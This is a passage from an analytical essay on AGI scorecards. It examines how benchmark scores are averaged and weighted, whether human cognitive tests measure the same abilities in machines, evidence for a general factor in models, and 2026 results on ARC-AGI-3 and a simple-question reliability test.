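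Fourati's GPT-4 comparison is not valid. The 6% comes from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), which tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. The 6% is also a harmonic mean of the results on 23 tasks, so Fourati compared one strict average with another. GPT-4o's ordinary average, which counts every question equally, was 22.3%, much closer to GPT-4's arithmetic score of 27%.

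The two averages also treat zeros differently. Kazemi and colleagues added one percentage point to every task score before calculating the harmonic mean, so a zero became 1%. If Fourati had also replaced zeros with 1%, GPT-4 would have scored about 12% on his measure, twice the 6% it was supposed to match.

The comparison for GPT-5 is also weak, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. If ARC-AGI-2 had included easier puzzles, GPT-5 would have scored higher on it without being more general. In his own appendix, Fourati applied his measure to 17 benchmarks and calculated 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The 17 benchmarks cover different abilities from the ten domains, so this gap does not refute the measure, but it does show that we should not expect its results to match ARC-AGI-2 scores.

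Two systems would be too few to show which average is best, even if the comparisons were sound. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it can't rank lower under any sensible average, whatever the weights. Researchers would need many systems with different strengths and a separate measure of how well each one handles varied work.

When neither system is better at everything, the choice of average can change which one ranks higher. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, DeepSeek R1 had an ordinary average of 34.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 23.9%, but by harmonic mean R1 scored 6.8% and Gemini scored 9.8%. R1 was far better at some tasks, such as counting objects, but scored zero on two others.

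Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean because people use these models for many purposes and need them to be reliable for each one. But they found that when a model scored below chance, it had usually stopped producing usable output before giving an answer. A technical failure on a few tasks can therefore lower the overall score. GPT-4o scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, and leaving those two out would raise its harmonic mean from 6% to almost 12%.

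### Weights and minimum scores

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain at 10%. If the weights could instead range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5 could score anywhere from 43.5% to 70.5%. The lowest score comes from giving 15% to each of its five weakest domains and 5% to each of the others, and the highest comes from the reverse. GPT-4's range would be 15.5% to 38.5%. GPT-5 therefore ranks above GPT-4 under any of these weights, although their exact totals depend on the weights chosen.

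*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses very different weights. It presents LAPITHS, a framework designed to judge whether an AI system resembles human cognition in its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The framework includes a generality score based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language) share half the weight, and sensory and motor ability gets the other half. Da Pelo and colleagues justify this by the importance of the body in human cognition.

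One group of researchers scored Centaur, a language model that another group had trained on records from 160 psychological experiments to predict human choices. Centaur got full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and zero for vision and for sensory and motor ability.

| Weighting | Centaur's generality |
|---|---|
| Half cognitive, half sensory and motor (LAPITHS) | 0.37 |
| Five equal domains | 0.60 |
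| Four cognitive domains only | 0.75 |

The same five ratings can make Centaur look narrow or fairly general, depending on the weights. With the LAPITHS weights, no system without senses and a body can score above 0.5, however good its thinking. The AGI score almost entirely excludes bodily skill, so such a system could score close to the maximum. The disagreement is about what general intelligence includes, so better test data would not resolve it.

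Da Pelo and colleagues checked how much some of their other weights matter. Their overall score for cognitive plausibility combines generality with how closely a system's mechanisms resemble those in theories of human cognition and how closely its behaviour matches people's. Centaur scored 0.42, but the result ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when they raised or lowered the weights by 30%. The AGI score would benefit from a similar check. However, they did not vary the half-and-half split within generality, which is probably the most debatable weight.

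Their framework also shows how hard it is to stop a high score from compensating for a low one in a weighted sum. They write that good performance should not make up for missing mechanisms, yet Centaur's 0.96 for matching human behaviour contributes more than half of its overall score of 0.42, while it scored only 0.17 for mechanisms. They give mechanisms a larger weight, which reduces the compensation but does not remove it.

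A minimum rule gives a system the score of its weakest domain, so high scores in other domains cannot make up for a low one. Burnell and colleagues use something similar when they ask whether a system is above the human median in all ten faculties, since one result below the median is enough to fail. A minimum rule suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system has any serious gap. It is a poor measure of progress, because it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and so does not show any of the improvements between them.

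### Profiles and totals

A cognitive profile lets readers apply their own priorities. Someone choosing a system to translate documents can ignore a zero for long-term storage, which would matter if they wanted an assistant for the next three months.

A profile still involves some averaging, because each domain score summarizes several abilities. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for transcribing speech with zero for rhythm. Burnell and colleagues would also have to combine several tasks into one score for each faculty, so their framework still requires some decisions about how to weight tasks and how far strength in one can offset weakness in another. These decisions are harder to notice when there is no single total.

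It is also hard to compare many systems by their profiles. One system is clearly ahead only if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in this sense, but two rivals released in the same month may be harder to rank. If each of ten domains were a coin toss between them, one or the other would win all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average. A government that wants to follow dozens of models over several years will need a summary, and if researchers do not provide one, journalists and companies will probably make their own.

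Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside a stricter measure such as his own. It would be better to publish the mean with the lowest domain score. GPT-5's result would then read "57%, lowest domain 0% (long-term memory storage)". This identifies the weakness Fourati wants to expose, and nobody has to choose a constant. The lowest score should appear next to the full profile, since otherwise a system with one zero would look as unbalanced as a system with four.

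### Points and distance

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that AI developers have come 57% of the way to AGI. Measuring that distance would require a unit such as years of work or amount of computing, and nobody designed the points to require equal amounts of either.

Suppose two systems each score 90% because each earns no points in one domain and full marks in the rest. The first has no long-term storage, and the second reacts too slowly to earn any points for speed. If faster chips would fix the second system but the first needs a new research idea, the second needs much less work to reach 100%. Their totals are the same because every domain is worth ten points, however much work it would take to earn them.

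Stricter averages also don't show how much work remains. Fourati's score of 24% for GPT-5 does not mean that three-quarters of the work is left. He treats the score as a measure of distance when he writes that the arithmetic mean puts GPT-5 past the halfway mark toward human-level proficiency, but his appendix warns against saying that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability has achieved a given fraction of AGI. Estimating when a system will reach 100% requires evidence about how quickly developers can close each remaining gap, which no average of current scores provides.

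## Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

A machine that does well on a scorecard's tests is credited with the abilities those tests measure in people. This inference is sound only if the tests measure the same abilities in machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so no reading, not even zero, would indicate the robot's condition.

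A machine's score on a human test may not reflect the ability that the test measures in people. The test questions may have been in the machine's training data, or the machine may solve them by a method that does not require the ability. The format may make a task much easier or harder for a machine than for a person. The score may also be a poor guide to the machine's other abilities, even those that usually accompany the tested ability in people.

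### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, so it can answer from memory. A model that has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and can work out half of the others will score 40% + (0.5 × 60%) = 70%, but only 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public, which makes accidental contamination hard to avoid.

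Testers can look for memorisation by rewording the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed models' scores. A model whose score changes may have memorised the original questions, or it may just be sensitive to wording. In either case the original score is a poor guide to what the model can do, because someone who can do the arithmetic can do it whatever the names are.

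Keeping test questions private prevents a model from memorising particular answers, but not from practising the type of task. A developer could train a model on a million generated matrix puzzles, and it might then do well on a private set without reasoning any better about anything else. People can practise for intelligence tests too, though not on that scale. To detect such practice, a tester needs different tasks that require the same ability. If a model does very well on matrix puzzles but cannot find the rules of an unfamiliar game, its puzzle score probably reflects practice with puzzles.

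### Solving the task another way

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for treating human-level results as evidence of human-like mechanisms. Their example is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Because of this training, its success is not evidence that it makes choices the way people do. Da Pelo and colleagues gave language models without this training a description of one experiment about how people learn from rewards. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference.

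Assuming that a machine reasons as humans do because it passes a human test is a less serious mistake for a scorecard than for a theory of the mind. DeepMind's framework judges what a system does, whatever method it uses. The method matters if it works only under test conditions, because the score then does not predict what the system will do elsewhere.

A word-learning test can measure different abilities in people and machines. In the California Verbal Learning Test, a person hears a list of 16 words five times and recalls as many as possible after each reading. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of this and 12 other psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published data from people. After the first reading, the models recalled an average of 13.5 words and people recalled 7.2. People then gained about 1.5 words per round,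 while the models got slightly worse. The models could copy from the list because it stayed in their context window, so their high scores were not evidence that they could learn a list and recall it the next day.

Even when people and models find the same things difficult, they may make different errors. In the 2-back task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People and models were both more likely to report a false match if the letter had appeared recently in a different position. But models also reported false matches for 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who checked only for the effect of recent letters would have missed this difference.

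### Formats that help or handicap machines

DeepMind's metacognition faculty includes judging how confident to be in an answer. In one of two measures of this ability, Hou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence. They then calculated the AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. People scored 0.71 and the models averaged 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

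The second method was to read the probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers, which testers can do with open-weight models. This worked well for 41 models and gave a result of 0.76. The models would therefore rank well below people on stated confidence but slightly above them on internal probabilities. Stated confidence is the fairer comparison, because people also have to report their confidence and because a user sees what the model states. But the low score on stated confidence does not mean that the models lacked information about which answers were likely to be right.

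Betting tasks have similar problems. In one, models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Google's Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and also tested the models with the labels swapped, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, so anyone using them to measure confidence should swap the labels first.

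### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it when they suspect that a test is biased, for example against people who are taking it in a second language. In symbols, the condition is

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should not change the scores we expect.

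Psychologists often assume a simple relationship between ability and score:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *α* is the average score of someone with an ability of zero, *λ* is the test's loading on that ability, and *ε* is random error. Suppose people average 10 + 5*ξ* on a 40-word vocabulary test, where *ξ* is verbal ability on a scale from 0 to 6. Someone with an ability of 2 would average 20. A model trained on several dictionaries might average 34 + *ξ*, so with the same ability of 2 it would average 36. A tester who applied the human formula would calculate its ability as (36 − 10) / 5 = 5.2.

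One example is digit span, a test in which the test-taker repeats a list of digits forward or in reverse order. Hou and colleagues measured accuracy on this test.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits forward | 33% | 75% |
| Three digits backward | 96% | 61% |

Almost everyone finds it easier to repeat three digits backward than nine forward. If digit span measured the same ability in the same way in models, they would also do better on the short backward lists, but they did worse. The digits stayed visible to the models, so repeating them forward required only copying, while reversing them required more. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so some of the difference comes from changes to the task. The gap between forward and backward accuracy was closer to the human gap in models with at least 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training).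 The study did not include closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

To test for invariance properly, researchers would give the same items to many people and many machines, then compare the intercepts (*α*) and loadings (*λ*) between the two groups. If only the loadings match, researchers can still use the test to compare members of the same group, but they cannot interpret a machine's score as a human level of ability, or claim human parity in that ability, unless the intercepts match too.

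Similar average scores do not show that a test measures the same thing in people and machines. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three language models answered a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Sühr and colleagues explain how such a model can still get a normal average score. If it answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the second answer counts as 2 because the scale is reversed, so the average is 3. This evidence concerns personality, but a total score on an ability test could hide differences in the same way.

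Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues report testing their scorecards for invariance. Such a test would be difficult to run, partly because it is unclear what a representative sample of AI systems would be. Sühr and colleagues note that a single public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals.

A scorecard can support useful claims even without measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in people and machines. If a system transcribes speech with fewer errors than people do, it is better at transcribing that kind of speech, whatever abilities it uses to do so. Invariance matters when someone uses the result to infer a broader ability, such as auditory processing or working memory.

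### Is there a machine *g*?

To look for a general factor like *g* in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models from a public leaderboard. They classified the tests under four of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

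The four broad abilities did not appear as separate factors. The planned statistical model gave impossible results (negative variances), and the model that fitted had a general factor and one smaller factor combining reading with knowledge. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor was stronger than in people partly because long AI tests contain little random error and all the tests were text-based. Short tests alone still had an average correlation of 0.63, so test length does not fully explain the stronger factor.

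Other studies have found different structures. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) identified three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's framework. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models and found a single factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also concluded that a popular leaderboard seemed to rank models on one characteristic.

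| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 text benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |

The methods differ, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But the result for psychological tasks is far below the others and slightly below the 40 to 60% typical of people. Models that do well on one text benchmark tend to do well on others, so a machine *g* exists as a statistical pattern. That pattern is much weaker on tasks like those on a cognitive scorecard.

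Hou and colleagues also tested whether psychologists' categories are useful for models. They divided their tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If these categories describe real abilities in models, a model's results on some tasks in a category should help predict its result on another, beyond what its overall level predicts. Using the categories reduced prediction error by only 3%, which was not a reliable improvement, and 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Simulations suggested that a grouping as strong as the one in people would usually have beaten at least 95% of random groupings. But a direct comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was inconclusive.

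Tests of the same domain can correlate less in models than in people, which makes domain scores harder to interpret. Among tests of working memory, digit span had a correlation of 0.32 with the 2-back and 3-back tasks in people but only 0.08 in models. A model's digit span score is therefore of little use for predicting its n-back scores, and an average of the two is a poor guide to its performance on other working-memory tasks. Results for narrow abilities are safer to interpret.

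### Whether the factor has changed

Krakauer collected scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of it. This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. When he removed the trend associated with release dates, the figure fell to 77%.

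Krakauer also compared models from different periods. The first component captured 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise, for instance by training models for programming or long reasoning.

The evidence for a decline is weak. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Correlations also tend to fall when benchmarks become too easy, because the remaining differences between high scores are mostly noise. Krakauer's figure drops further, to 64%, for four models released after September 2024 and tested on four benchmarks, but he acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. His tests did not confirm a second factor in any period.

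Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he subtracted the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the first component is almost an equally weighted average of the five benchmark scores. Subtracting it leaves each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average, which must add up to about zero. For five equally variable scores, this constraint alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that improving one ability harms another.

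### Whether it only reflects training compute

Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor may simply reflect training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The studies of machine *g* mostly recorded only the number of parameters, so they can only partly test this explanation.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability. Hou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithm of that number and their first component. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the component's share of the variation fell from 39% to 27%. Kearns did a similar calculation with 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size accounts for much, but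 not all, of the pattern, and the amount and quality of training data may account for more of it.

Kearns also thinks that earlier researchers mistook size for ability. In a standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's own analysis includes each AI model's number of parameters and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It split the dominant factor into several, the largest of which accounted for 41%. However, the split was almost the same when the analysis kept the S-shaped relationship but left out size. Whether a single factor dominates can therefore depend on how scores are assumed to rise with ability.

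A factor caused by compute could still be useful for prediction, since models that score high on it would be better at many things. But it would help predict only the abilities that improve with more training, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing new long-term memories.

### Model or system

People usually take cognitive tests without calculators, notes or the internet, but many AI products include all three. A tester has to decide whether to assess the model alone or the whole system, including the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions).

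Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system. Companies often do not disclose how their products work, and an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the other components. Even if that were possible, testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has parts with different functions, and nobody tests those parts separately to decide whether a person is intelligent.

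They also see drawbacks to allowing tools. The intelligence attributed to a model would depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also replace the ability being tested, as when a system searches the internet during a history test, so they want testers to consider for each test whether to allow tools.

Krakauer goes further, arguing that writing, mathematics and other tools are responsible for most of what is distinctive about human thought, so testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write. This is a good reason to allow tools in tests of practical work, but a weaker reason to allow them in every test, because psychologists take away people's notes to measure memory.

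Whether a tool should count as part of a system's ability can depend on what the tool contributes. A date that a system looks up on the internet comes from someone else's records, but notes it wrote during an earlier task hold information from its own experience, which is what long-term memory is for. It therefore seems reasonable to count such notes as memory if they are a normal part of the system and it decides what to write and can find it later. A calculator should count when the task is to complete a tax return, but not when the test measures mental arithmetic.

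Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools in their memory tests to expose "capability contortions", whereas DeepMind's approach shows what a user can rely on. Testers could report results both with and without tools and describe the harness. A large gap between the two results would show users that the system depends heavily on its tools.

### The critics' case and the replies

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and instead develop tests specifically for AI. They argue that a human test is based on a theory of how people differ, and that its designers choose and calibrate the questions using people's answers. Machines may differ from one another in other ways, so a concept such as working memory may not describe them usefully, even if the questions are well adapted to machines and absent from their training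 data.

They also criticise a common way of validating AI benchmarks. Designers may claim that a new benchmark measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on older intelligence benchmarks. If the older ones do not measure intelligence, that agreement is evidence against the new one. A better test would be a prediction that could easily turn out to be wrong.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models. They cite work in which researchers recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Reliable rankings are of limited help to a scorecard, though, because human parity depends on how high a model scores, not just on its rank.

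A separate objection follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, under which a collection of fixed skills is not general intelligence. A model trained separately for each of the AGI score's 47 abilities might score 100% and still fail at a 48th that an educated adult could learn in an afternoon. Adding that ability to the list would not solve the problem, because a developer could train for it too. Ilić and Gignac raise the related question of whether their general factor reflects "achievement" rather than intelligence.

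Scorecard designers can make it harder to pass with memorised answers by rewording questions, keeping them private and varying their format. Both scorecards also include some tests of learning, such as the AGI score's card-sorting test, but a developer could still train a model extensively on similar games.

Testing whether scores predict performance on new tasks addresses both objections more directly. If a reasoning score predicts which systems will succeed at unfamiliar reasoning tasks, it measures something broader than practised skills, whether or not machines reason as people do. The demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues predicted success on new tasks fairly well, but less well on entirely new benchmarks.

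Kearns left out each of 19 tasks in turn, estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, and the capability estimates did better on all 19 tasks. Test results therefore help predict performance on other tasks in ways that model size does not. But all 19 tasks came from the same collection of text problems, and Kearns fitted each prediction using the lower four-fifths of scores on the missing task. A scorecard's domain scores would need to predict how systems perform at unfamiliar work before anyone has seen them attempt it, which is harder.

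## Where AI systems stand in each domain in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are jagged, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. Kelly and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier" that includes tasks of great technical complexity but excludes some that seem trivial. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, ranked first on an index of difficult tests in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In the same month, it was consistently right on only 73.7% of the question groups in a Google DeepMind test of simple questions.

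Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for any model newer than GPT-5, which scored 57% in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues had not added one to their official site by 19 August 2026. The evidence on later systems comes from separate tests, which often cover different models and only some of which include a human comparison group. These results help show where AI systems are strong or weak, but they do not give a new overall score.

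### Knowledge, mathematics and programming

GPT-5 already had 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so newer models can gain at most one more point in these domains. Two harder tests, on which most educated adults could answer very little, still show progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

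By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Even these strong areas are somewhat uneven. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 for mathematics alone, a record, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable's 167. The index ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with a human programmer.

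### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment, work out the rules, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games are meant to require only basic knowledge that everyone shares. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

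The two scores come from different harnesses. A game can last for hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model new requests throughout. The standard harness gives the model the information it needs to solve the game and any notes it chose to keep, but not its earlier hidden reasoning. The second harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can build on what it has already worked out.

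| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The second harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. More reasoning helped a good deal in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the second. This suggests that Astra spent much of its effort in the standard harness recovering things it had already worked out. Astra was also about 3.7 times faster overall in the second harness, and it used 49% fewer tokens there on games it solved in both.

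In the row for no reasoning, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model that does no hidden reasoning should have little of it to preserve. Keeping the earlier conversation may matter as much as keeping the reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible notes, which carried over to the next request, but that is a guess.

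*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. Its title overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the second harness adds no knowledge of the games but lets the model keep its train of thought from one move to the next, as people do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside researchers' criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, but that does not explain this gap, which comes from what the model retains.

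The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, although outsiders cannot read the reasoning it preserves.

The human comparison is unusually good. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. To motivate them, it paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which is stricter than a median that includes people who gave up.

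When run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. A typical successful player would beat the median on roughly half the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might need far more trial and error to solve a game. It now finds that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people if they grasp a game's rules, but often they don't grasp them.

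In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. That experiment measured the model together with its tools, and the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the results can't support a claim of human parity.

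The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by the Australian computing society ACS, says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency "rather than all of human intelligence". On a scorecard, that would make it strong evidence for one domain, though it may not cover all of that domain, because models have done much worse on other reasoning tests that use pictures.

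### Switching between rules

GPT-5 did not earn the AGI score's one point for adaptation because it failed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) appears to contradict that result. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5, their own versions of this test and two others. On the text versions of all three tests, the top models matched or exceeded the human range, and the researchers count GPT-5 among the top two. Models did best on card sorting.

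The two evaluations mark the test differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give the point only to a system that makes fewer than 15 errors in total, so a near miss and a hopeless performance both score zero. In the newer study, the rule changes after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule is

score = 5 / number of guesses needed

A player who makes one mistake and then gets five right needs six guesses and scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The final score is the average over all the rules, with zero for any rule the player never completes. The 11 human participants averaged 0.78 when they had to remember earlier moves and 0.84 when those moves stayed on the screen. The second figure is the right one to compare with the models, because their input always included the full history.

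GPT-5's settings are more likely than that history to explain why it failed one test and apparently did well on the other. In the study, GPT-5 reasoned at its medium setting on every turn. Hendrycks and colleagues used its "Auto" mode, in which a router may send a simple-looking request, such as sorting a card, to the faster model. The tests may also differ in length, and a fixed limit of 15 errors is harder to meet in a longer test. The history is an unlikely explanation because it never reveals the current rule, and an ordinary chat also keeps earlier moves in view.

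The newer result is probably the better guide to what models of that generation could do, since it comes from graded scores and three runs per condition. So it seems reasonable to place rule switching near the human level, at least for cards described in words, though the human sample was small and included only adults under 30. Weaker models still had trouble when they saw the cards as pictures. They made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

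### Visual reasoning and visual working memory

The same study gives the clearest evidence that models reason much better about text than about pictures. One of its tests uses matrix puzzles like those in the AGI score. Another tests spatial working memory by having the player open boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, each of which reappears in a new box once found. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors, such as reopening a box already known to be empty.

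| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles in text, multiple choice | 43% | 54% |
| Matrix puzzles in text, open answer | 44% | 61% |
| Matrix puzzles in pictures | 81% | 28% |
| Hidden tokens, hard version, text | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hidden tokens, hard version, pictures | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Hidden tokens, hard version, pictures and text | 0.98 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 found every token in the hard picture version, but it made many unnecessary or impossible guesses. Adding a text description raised its score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description only repeated information from the picture. Models struggled to use the state of the game even though they could see it. The people in the table could also see their earlier moves. Without that help, they scored 0.89 on the hard picture version and attributed most of their mistakes to forgetting which boxes they had opened.

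The advantage on text puzzles is less impressive than it looks, because only nine people took them and they found them exhausting, rating the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. These puzzles consist of strings of characters that follow rules such as "an even number of vowels". The human figure for the picture puzzles comes from an earlier study with different participants, but a gap of 53 points is too large for such differences to explain. The best of the ten models on picture puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, got 49% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

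Half of the AGI score's points for induction come from matrix puzzles presented in words. If people find this format unnatural, an AI system's high percentile partly reflects how badly the human sample did.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also compared which conditions were hard for people and for models. Only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had roughly the same order of difficulty as people. The other eight models either showed no relationship to the human order or tended to do relatively better where people struggled. All ten models are now fairly old, and their successors may have closed some of the gap in vision. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from simpler questions.

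### Getting simple questions right every time

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote a seed question for each skill, such as counting mugs in a picture, and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

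GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and got 92.4% of prompt families right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of families right every time, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. Astra therefore failed about one in thirteen families, but it was wrong on only about one in 45 attempts at individual questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) mistakenly reports the one-in-thirteen figure as the best model's failure rate on individual easy questions.

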